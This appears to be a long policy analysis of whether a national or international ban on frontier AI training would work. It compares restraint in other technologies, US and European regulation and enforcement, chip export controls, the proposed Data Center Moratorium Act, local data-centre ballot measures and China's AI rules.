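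Selection can also hide cases of restraint. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected dozens of cases in which governments or companies delayed or abandoned a technology that many people had thought inevitable. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that get built become famous, while cancelled ones are recorded only in archives. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

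Maas's list of abandoned technologies offers less support for a statutory ban than for his point, which is correct, that people call technologies inevitable too readily. In most cases, a government cancelled its own project, which it could do by cutting the budget. Many cases had little to do with danger. Soviet officials, for example, abandoned an early national computer network largely because ministries were fighting each other. Maas treats the survey as preliminary and doubts that AI will be easy to restrain. He notes that several abandoned technologies needed years of spending before they became useful, whereas AI developers can sell each new model while they work on the next.

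### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

| | TikTok | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Large | Almost none | Moderate, after heavy investment | Potentially enormous |
| Actors to control | One owner and a few app stores and hosts | Any skilled fertility laboratory | Four main utilities in Germany, one plant in Austria | Five to ten American developers |
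| Visibility of a violation | Immediate | A pregnancy or birth | Immediate | Low before release |
| Military value | Intelligence for China | None | Little in these countries | High |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in the number of companies and the scale of their equipment. Both need enormous sites with heavy electrical connections, which a government can find fairly easily. But an inspector can tell from outside whether a reactor is running, and not whether a data center is training a forbidden model, because the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions. To check, the inspector needs access to the company's records and probably to its machines.

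TikTok is the closest match to frontier AI on profit, and its ban is a discouraging precedent. Users loved the product, and many small businesses depended on it. Rozenshtein describes how even legislators who had voted for the ban lost their nerve as the deadline approached. Chatbots have also become part of ordinary life. Limiting a ban to new training runs would leave existing models available and anger fewer users, which is a strong practical argument for that limit.

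Frontier AI differs from all the other cases in its military value. Austria and Germany had both renounced nuclear weapons, so closing power plants did not weaken their armies, and reproductive cloning had no military use. The TikTok act was supposed to make the United States safer by ending Chinese control of the app, but the president still declined to enforce it for a year. The president would have to enforce a frontier AI ban against companies whose products the armed forces want. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use Claude, and a president who shared the Pentagon's view would have a stronger motive to ignore a training ban than anyone had to ignore the TikTok act.

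## Statistical comparisons of American and European regulation

Researchers compared American and European rules on 100 randomly chosen risks and found almost no average difference in strictness. This contradicts the common assumption that Europe bans risky things and America permits them. A few laws on TikTok, cloning and nuclear power are too small a sample to test that assumption. The two systems differ more clearly in how they enforce their rules.

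### A hundred risks chosen at random

For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues collected every published list of risks they could find. The 403 lists had 11,992 entries. They removed entries that were about other regions or too vague to study and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 risks, from nuclear power to burglary. They drew 100 of these at random.

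Two researchers then scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They compared federal and state law in the United States with EU law and the strictest national laws they could find in Western Europe. They also calculated a second set of scores that gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of.

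The average difference was −0.02 without these weights and 0.04 with them. The weighted figure has a sampling error of about ±0.07, so a large average difference is very unlikely if the scoring was sound.

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. One risk moving from −1 to +1 raises the average of 100 risks by 0.02, so these increases are equivalent to three to six risks making that change.

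| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Change towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Change towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Repeated or complicated changes | 12 |

Even the split of 21 to 14 is weak evidence of a trend. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each change, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

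The scoring involved a lot of judgement. One researcher's scores favoured Europe by about 0.10 more than the other's, a bigger gap than the weighted change over 35 years. When the two knew little about the European rules, one tended to record a tie and the other an American lead. Both found the same small drift towards Europe after 1990, so the trend is more reliable than the level of the scores. But Hammitt and colleagues warn that even the trend could partly come from their sources, since an American team could find old American rules more easily than old European ones. Of the 33 ties, 12 were risks for which they found no rules at all.

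The scale is a bigger problem for comparing bans, because Europe scored +1 whether it had outlawed a product or set a slightly lower limit than the United States. If the method were applied to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, 2023 would probably score −1, because the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. From 2024, when the EU adopted the act, the score would be +1. That would count as a complete reversal, although neither side has ever forbidden anyone to train a model.

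### Vogel's reversal

The political scientist David Vogel interprets the same decades differently. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary in The Regulatory Review of his book of the same name, he argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were usually stricter until about 1990, and European ones afterwards. He relies on prominent cases. The United States led in regulating car emissions, pesticides and ozone-depleting chemicals. Europe later banned hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed, and bisphenol A in baby bottles, and restricted genetically modified crops.

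Vogel gives three reasons for the change. Europeans became alarmed about new risks more often than Americans did. Republicans turned against environmental regulation, while European conservatives often supported it. And American officials increasingly had to assess a risk rigorously before acting on it, whereas the EU adopted the precautionary principle.

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two colleagues, combines the 100-risk sample with about a dozen case studies. In a summary of the same name for the Jacques Delors Institute, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) report its conclusion that Europe and the United States both applied precaution occasionally and selectively. Europe became stricter on genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States on tobacco smoke, fine-particle air pollution, terrorism and mad cow disease. For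 example, before anyone had shown that a transfusion could transmit the human form of mad cow disease, American regulators turned away blood donors who had spent several months in Britain.

The two books mostly agree about the cases they share. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) explains that they disagree about how to generalise from those cases. A random sample treats every risk equally, while Vogel chose risks that he considered important and that businesses had caused.

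Weighting risks by the deaths they cause can change which side looks stricter. Suppose Europe is stricter on one risk that kills 10,000 people a year, and the United States is stricter on nine that kill 100 each. The United States leads by nine to one if every risk counts equally, but Europe leads by 10,000 to 900 if risks are weighted by deaths.

Wiener and colleagues tested part of Vogel's defence by looking only at the risks in their sample that businesses had caused. Of at least 80 such risks, only five went from being regulated more strictly in the United States to being regulated more strictly in Europe. They also doubt that weighting the risks by importance would help Vogel, since tobacco and fine particles are among the deadliest risks in either book, and the United States became stricter on both.

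Their last argument is weaker. They say the 5 or 6% of risks that moved towards Europe would have to be many times as important as the rest to support Vogel. But that percentage is a net figure, and 21 of the 100 risks in their data moved towards Europe. Without the 12 complicated cases, the net change in the unweighted scores is 0.11. It would be 0.31 if each of those 21 risks counted double. Nobody has shown that they deserve double weight, but Vogel would not need an extreme assumption to find a substantial shift.

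The random sample is better evidence about regulation in general, but it is less useful for predicting what governments will do about frontier AI, which is much more prominent than most of the 2,878 risks and involves a much larger industry. Vogel's cases resemble AI more closely, but he did not select them systematically, so we can't tell how typical they are.

Vogel's explanations are also uncertain. Wiener and colleagues point out that the United States began requiring cost-benefit assessments of new rules at least a decade before 1990, and that the EU began using similar assessments from 2001. If such assessments hold back precaution, their timing does not fit a shift in precaution towards Europe. Party politics is a more plausible explanation for environmental law, but it applies less well to AI because some Republicans also want restrictions.

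Who would pay for a restriction is probably a better guide to whether it is adopted than a continent's general attitude to risk. Europe's restrictions on hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops fell heavily on American exporters, and a European ban on frontier AI would also mostly affect American companies. The EU also adopted strict chemical rules that burdened its own large industry, so who pays is not decisive, but it helps explain why the EU could restrict some products more easily than the United States could.

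### Enforcement through lawsuits

Hammitt and colleagues compared rules on paper and did not check whether anyone enforced them. The political scientist Robert Kagan studied what happens after a rule is made. His *Adversarial Legalism* (2001) describes an American system in which lawyers and the parties they represent fight over policy in court. European countries rely more on officials, who have wider discretion and settle more disputes by negotiation. Kagan attributes the American system to a deep distrust of both government and big business, and to the division of power among many institutions. That division also creates the many veto points in Congress.

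In the 1970s and 1980s, diseases caused by asbestos were five to ten times as common among Dutch workers as among American ones. But Dutch workers brought fewer than ten lawsuits against employers between 1981 and 1991, because they could claim from a public compensation programme. Americans had filed an estimated 200,000 claims by 1992.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Regulatory Encounters* (Kagan and Axelrad, 2000), a book of ten case studies. Nearly every one follows a single multinational company doing the same kind of business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. Because the company and its activity are roughly constant, differences in its experience are more likely to come from the legal system.

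The companies usually found American rules more detailed, less predictable and more expensive to follow, with harsher penalties, although the substance of the law often differed only slightly. In most cases the extra legal conflict did not clearly give the public more protection, but there were exceptions. For example, a waste company had to install a thicker liner under its new dumps in California and Pennsylvania than under its British one.

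These studies may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers depended on companies that would open their files, and sometimes let managers suggest the topic. One manufacturer steered them towards waste disposal because it had no trouble with air pollution rules. The studies also cover only large companies in the 1990s. The focus on large companies is less of a drawback for frontier AI, where the main developers are large too.

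Kagan's theory predicts that an AI ban would involve slower rules, more lawsuits and harsher penalties in the United States than in Europe. The penalties fit well so far, since the Sanders-Casar bill includes prison for executives while the AI Act relies mainly on fines. The lawsuits also fit, since xAI sued and got Minnesota's ban on tools for making fake nude images suspended, and private claims changed Clearview's business more than European fines did.

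The prediction about speed needs more care because Kagan's evidence concerns how officials apply laws, not how quickly legislatures pass them. The EU took years to pass the AI Act and start enforcing it. A self-executing American ban would not have to wait for agencies to write rules, but it would still face lawsuits, and a court could let training continue until they ended.

American regulation is less combative when one federal agency in Washington makes the decisions. Kagan and Axelrad found that companies considered American licensing of genetically engineered medicines, and American review of new chemicals, at least as efficient as the foreign equivalents. This suggests that a single federal AI regulator could work more smoothly than enforcement divided among states and courts. But a drug company has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency because it needs approval for its next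 product. A developer under a flat ban cannot get approval, so it has much less to lose by suing. These findings therefore support requiring approval more than they support a ban.

In *Regulation in a Litigious State* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Kagan calls regulatory litigation "costly, very slow, and often infuriating" but considers it essential when a company persistently breaks the rules. A developer that kept training after a ban would fit that description.

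Europe may also be moving closer to the American system. Bignami and Kelemen discuss "Eurolegalism" in *Varieties of legal order*, a collection of essays on Kagan's work. Kelemen has argued that the EU relies on detailed rules and lawsuits partly because Brussels has too few officials to enforce its laws directly. The Dutch charity's decision to go to court over Grok instead of waiting for regulators is consistent with his argument.

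### Datasets of AI laws

Researchers now count and classify AI laws across countries, but none of the recent datasets measures strictness year by year as Hammitt and colleagues did. The simplest method is to count statutes, as Stanford HAI does. Its count puts the United States first among G20 countries and lists 10 AI laws for France, 9 for Italy and 5 for Germany. The ranking has no entry for the EU, so it omits the AI Act, which matters more than most of the laws counted. It includes only one law for China, although Chinese agencies have issued binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

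Counting agency rules distorts the comparison in a different way, because an order that removes a restriction can add to the total just as a new restriction does. Stanford HAI found 58 AI-related U.S. federal regulations in 2025, when the Trump administration was trying to reduce regulation.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts documents on general-purpose AI into binding law, non-binding guidance and strategies. It does not cover the United States. The EU has binding law, while Britain has only guidance. France and Germany also have only guidance of their own, though EU law applies in both. The study also checks which of six features official definitions of general-purpose AI mention. EU definitions mention all six. British definitions mention three and omit high-impact capabilities, the feature a ban on frontier models would most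 need to define. British legislators would have to write that part of the definition themselves or borrow it.

The results of statistical comparisons can depend on which documents are counted. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares the EU, the United States and China by counting how often official texts mention different forms of regulation. Binding legislation accounts for 13.6% of the mentions in the American texts, but those texts include a voluntary risk framework and the White House's non-binding AI Bill of Rights, so a low figure was almost inevitable. The figure is weak evidence of how willing Congress or the states are to legislate.

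International rankings often measure something other than legal restrictions on AI developers. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries on how well they protect democratic values, and it puts Britain among the top five although Britain has no law on frontier AI. *AI Regulation Map* (riadeane, 2026) scores 196 countries with an automated research system. Automation lets people cover more countries, but they still have to decide what to score. The map's creator, a software engineer with no policy background, asks readers to help improve the method.

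Enforcement data would be more useful than any of these counts. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) surveys enforcement as well as legislation in the EU, Britain, the United States and several other countries. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026) finds that authorities mostly act against AI companies under privacy, data protection and cybersecurity law. Such cases can show how quickly a regulator acts and whether companies pay their fines, but not how often a developer would obey a limit on training, because neither the United States nor any European country has such a limit.

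## Whether a national ban moves the work abroad: companies, chips and data centres

The most common objection to a US limit on training, even one that Congress passed, the courts upheld and a president enforced, is that developers in other countries would build the same models, or that American companies would move abroad to do it. Koonin (2026) makes this case in *Regulating AI Development*, written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI inside their borders, but he thinks no country can control AI development, because researchers publish the methods, anyone can rent computing power, and a finished model is a file that people can copy in seconds. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that found it intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source".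 In Koonin's view, rules that slowed only Western developers would give the lead to countries with less accountability.

People who want a worldwide halt reply that frontier AI depends on equipment that very few companies can make. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than ten years to rebuild the AI chip supply chain. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can find them. They conclude that a few governments acting together could stop frontier training.

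The two sides are partly talking about different models. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented machines, which he says outsiders could not distinguish from a weather forecast. If its developer used 15 trillion tokens, training it would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25. Inspectors might well miss that training run, but the pause would not cover it anyway.

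Koonin's argument gets stronger with time. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 5.5 × 10^24 in five years. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on frontier training needing more than 100,000 chips, and they concede that a halt gets harder every month.

### Leaving a market and moving a laboratory

Companies keep some AI products out of places whose laws they dislike. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report from the research group GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the same was true of 7% in Britain. Regulation was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and data protection law mattered most. The report found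 no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models.

The delays vary a great deal. The table also uses examples from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* and BuzzArena's *iOS 27.3*.

| Product | Delay in the EU compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | 71 days; software developers had access at once |
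| Google's AI Overviews | Nine months, and then only in some countries |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Left out of the original release |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones | Still unavailable; expected in 2027 at the earliest |

Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model for part of those 71 days. Britain never had to wait for the highest-ranked model.

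Companies and regulators disagree about who causes such delays. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires it to give rival assistants the same access to the iPhone as its own. According to MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026), Apple offered to open the phone gradually over 18 months and the Commission refused. The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU* reported that a Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs, so Apple is probably right that a duty specific to phones and tablets explains the delay, but that does not prove that Apple could not comply.

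Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank. But a company loses sales for as long as it stays out of the market. Google eventually released its Bard chatbot in the EU after talks with the Irish regulator (Euronews, 2024). GovAI found that delays had become rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The US government caused the largest interruption since then, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June.

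None of these companies moved its research. A developer can keep a model out of France and still train in California, so the delays show what European customers lose under a strict law but provide very little evidence about where laboratories go. Under a training ban, the company would instead have to give up the project or move its staff, chips and weights to another country.

There is little evidence that frontier developers would move abroad, and Koonin names no laboratory that has. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but took it back within days. No leading developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. Slade, Stockton and colleagues write in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Elon Musk left California for Texas in 2021 to avoid regulation. But a company can move its headquarters much more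 easily than its engineers, and Tesla, which moved its headquarters to Texas that year, opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

Smaller organisations and individuals do move, and they don't need a gigawatt of electricity in the new country. The start-up Manus, which builds AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, after American rules made it hard for Chinese AI companies to raise money in the United States. In 2001 the stem cell scientist Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Cambridge because Britain's rules on embryo research were clearer and more permissive.

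A British ban would be the easiest to avoid by moving the work abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could transfer a project to its existing laboratories in California. An American company moving abroad to avoid an American ban would face more obstacles. Export law already covers model weights, so sending them abroad could require a licence from the same government that had banned the work. Congress could also forbid American citizens to train a banned model anywhere in the world. There is a precedent for restricting Americans' work abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and many of those working there stopped.

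Anthropic's response to an export control order in June is the closest there has been to a test of whether a ban would drive companies abroad. The company lost its two best models in an afternoon and responded by negotiating. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that it added safeguards and offered the government wider early access to its models. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A company has less reason to stay and negotiate if the law is permanent and no official can make an exception.

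### Who makes the chips

A developer that moved abroad would still need chips, and so would any foreign rival hoping to replace it. Each stage of chip production has only a few suppliers.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Taiwan, South Korea |
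| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States cannot control the chip supply chain from its own territory, so it has a rule that covers chips made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

American export controls since 2022 are the best evidence of how such a system works, and they have been unsteady. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half of what the manufacturer sold in the United States and required independent testing, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By 11 May 2026 officials had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable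 AMD chips for companies linked to China, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

China then kept most of the chips out itself, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, and then stopped shipping them without saying why.

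Those 600,000 chips are an enormous amount of computing power. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that during training. Together the chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in

10^27 / (600,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.2 million seconds,

or about seven weeks. If Chinese officials changed their minds, a single delivery could make up for a lot of earlier restraint.

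Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes a Singaporean company that provides them with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the administration issued rules to restrict this practice. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year, although Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other customers. Even the lower estimate is more than four times the licensed trade at its October rate. This suggests that for years the controls restricted the chips' location more than their use by Chinese companies.

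The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) repeats ratings from Stanford's AI Index, which come from people who compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's 1,449. On this scale, a lead of 54 points means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 58% of the time:

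1 / (1 + 10^(−54/400)) ≈ 0.58.

Such ratings probably understate the gap on long, difficult tasks, where casual users cannot judge the results. Nobody can say how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. But the record does not suggest that a chip embargo alone would hold China back for a decade.

A ban would in some ways be easier to enforce than these controls. The present policy is to sell as many chips as possible to every country except China, so chips or computing can reach Chinese companies through many other countries. A government that wanted to stop frontier training everywhere could restrict total chip production by agreement with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But those countries would have to give up a large part of their export income, and the chips already sold would keep working.

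A national ban without export controls could even help foreign developers. American companies are the largest buyers of AI chips. If they stopped training new models and cut their orders, manufacturers would look for other customers, and chips would become cheaper and easier to get abroad.

### The moratorium bill and its export clause

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) is meant to keep AI work from moving abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate in March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. At present that means practically every country, including Britain and the Netherlands. The sponsors want to stop "a global race", according to the Office of Senator Bernie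 Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent for this kind of pressure. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and barred its members from trading them with countries that had not joined. Outsiders had to join or lose their supply, and eventually every country joined. But manufacturers soon had affordable substitutes for those chemicals. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no substitute, and it might respond to an embargo by building its own chip industry instead.

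The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or server racks that use a great deal of power. Without the ban on upgrades, a company could install newer chips in an old building. The bill would slow frontier development but not stop it, because companies could keep training with the machines they had, and better methods would let them do more with those machines each year.

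The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Some of these conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk. They might attract voters who worry about jobs and bills, but each condition also gives the industry's supporters something else to oppose.

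### What voters decided in November

Local voters acted on data centres without Congress. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a complete count for the elections of 3 November, in which voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Many news reports said that 33 of 45 measures had passed, but that figure came from an unfinished count. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that by early the next morning 33 had passed, six more were on course to pass, one had failed and five places had reported nothing. For the whole year, Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia figures showing that voters chose tighter limits in 46 of 47 decided cases.

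Trackers disagree about what to count, but they agree that the industry won once, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects.

Most of the measures were less drastic than the results suggest. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Several measures only paused construction, some for 180 days. But Granville, Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, and a Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

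About 77% of voters supported the limits, but Slade and colleagues counted only 265,967 votes in total. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the votes took place where opposition was already organised. The results are good evidence that a local campaign can beat a rich industry. They are weak evidence of national opinion and, like the November exit poll, of little use for judging support for a ban on training. Koonin thinks that Americans who oppose AI mostly object to its uses and its energy needs.

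A 25-megawatt cap is an obstacle to the largest training runs. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site under the cap can hold about 18,000 H100 chips, which are as fast as H200s. They could complete 10^25 operations in about 16 days, but would need more than four years for 10^27. Newer chips perform more operations with the same power, and a company can divide a run between sites, although that is harder to do efficiently.

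### Whether building shrank or moved

A 25-megawatt limit in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion data centre that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. No AI statute in America or Europe has yet stopped a project of that size. Planning law works here because the building is visible, and a town can refuse it without proving that AI is dangerous or defining superintelligence. Developers would also find it hard to argue that a limit on electrical demand restricts speech.

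A month after that vote, it is too early to tell whether Amazon will build less because of it or build somewhere else, but older limits in other places give some idea.

| Place | Limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | The grid operator largely stopped offering connections to new data centres from about 2022 | Data centres still raised their share of Ireland's electricity to 22% in 2024 |
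| Amsterdam area | A one-year pause from 2019, then a cap on growth | Building resumed more slowly |
| Netherlands | A national pause on the largest sites in 2022, then a rule confining them to two northern areas | Meta abandoned a huge project at Zeewolde |
| Singapore | A pause from 2019 to 2022 | Developers built rapidly across the border in Johor, Malaysia |

Ireland's demand kept growing because existing sites used more of the capacity that the grid operator had already promised them. In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new data centres again if they bring their own power supply. American law often protects approved projects much as Ireland protected existing sites, so the November votes will mostly affect later projects. According to National Law Review, owners of existing sites may be able to charge higher rents. Local limits could therefore strengthen the companies that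 already have the most computing power.

Meta announced a large data centre in Spain in the same month that it suspended the Dutch one. It had planned the Spanish site earlier, so it did not simply move the project, but it clearly had alternatives. Johor is a clearer case of relocation. Developers wanted to be near Singapore, and Malaysia had land and power an hour away.

Much of the world's Bitcoin mining, which uses specialised computers to secure a digital currency, moved abroad within months of China's ban in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share fell from 46% in April to about zero in July. By the end of August the American share had doubled to 35%. Worldwide mining fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year. The centre estimated that by early 2022 China again had about a fifth of the total, which suggests that many miners there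 had gone underground.

This is evidence against a national ban, because it shows that computing hardware can move across the world in months. But mining was unusually easy to move. The machines worked in any warehouse with cheap power, miners needed few skilled staff, and no government tried to stop the equipment from leaving. AI training depends far more on specialised buildings, scarce engineers and export licences.

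A few states could restrict more building than any town could. The Texas governor paused new data centre connections to the grid during an energy audit. A pause in Texas would matter because the state is growing faster than any other. Slade and colleagues, whose outlet campaigns against data centres, count six newly elected governors who support moratoria. Under a national moratorium, companies could not move to another state, but the Gulf countries, among others, would welcome them.

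### China and the case for an agreement

Johnson objected that under a moratorium the United States would lose its lead to China. China regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow censorship rules, and many must register their models and pass a security assessment. But those rules exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public. Like the AI Act, they let a company train a model of any size.

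In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Those standards could cover training. In the same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay has no legal force, but it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders see AI only as an opportunity.

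The export controls that China proposed on 16 October cover 23 AI technologies. They would restrict what Chinese companies send abroad, with exemptions for technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). They would not limit what those companies build at home, and they might make relocation harder, since a Chinese developer that wanted to leave would need permission to take restricted technology with it.

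Koonin doubts that any treaty would hold. Countries promised to cut greenhouse gases and often failed to, because the costs were immediate and others shared the benefits. The temptation to cheat on an AI treaty would be greater, he argues, because AI also brings military power. An open society would also find cheating harder to hide than an authoritarian one. He would limit agreements to narrow subjects such as AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems. Niall Ferguson, also writing for Hoover, disagrees and wants a détente with China built on AI arms control.

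Koonin differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over whether each government would want to keep the agreement. If AI is chiefly a source of power, Koonin is right that a country gains by cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government which believed superintelligence would kill its own people would have no more reason to build it in secret than to attack itself. Their argument is logically sound, but it requires leaders to be almost certain of a disaster that experts dispute. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10% might still decide that losing to a rival was worse.

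Several heads of leading AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, say they would slow down if others did, according to the findings in S. 4214. Such promises are easy to make while nobody else has agreed, but Congress could test them by passing a ban that takes effect only once China adopts a comparable one. A conditional law would answer Johnson's objection and give American negotiators a definite offer to make. Burnham's proposed international compact could supply common definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies definitions as a frequent obstacle even among governments that broadly agree.

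### What one country could achieve alone

An unconditional American ban would still delay some systems, because the companies closest to building them are American. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the best foreign developer is and how fast it can continue. Suppose American companies would have reached some dangerous ability in T months, the best foreign developer is g months behind, and after the ban it advances at s times the previous American pace. The ban then delays that ability by

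(T + g) / s − T months.

The table assumes that T is 24 and g is 8. Both numbers are invented.

| Foreign pace after the ban, compared with the American pace before it | Delay |
|---|---|
| Half as fast | 40 months |
| Equally fast | 8 months |
| A quarter faster | Under 2 months |

The size of the American lead matters less than how fast Chinese developers would advance after a ban. They might slow down without American research to build on or American models to learn from. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. They might also speed up if they could hire American engineers and buy the chips that American companies no longer wanted. The export clause in S. 4214 is therefore more important than it looks. A training ban could delay frontier development by several years if it came with strict export controls, but might barely delay it without them.

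A delay of several years would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or researchers used it to make AI safer. Otherwise, the same AI capabilities would be developed later, probably in a country where American voters have no influence. A supporter of the ban can still prefer a later danger to an earlier one, but someone who thinks American developers are much more careful than Chinese ones may not.

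A ban on training in the EU or Britain would hardly delay frontier AI development, since American companies are ahead and would continue. Europe has more influence over the supply of chips. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to anyone, the world could not expand production of the best chips for many years. However, the existing machines would keep running, and the US government would put enormous pressure on the Dutch government to reverse its decision.
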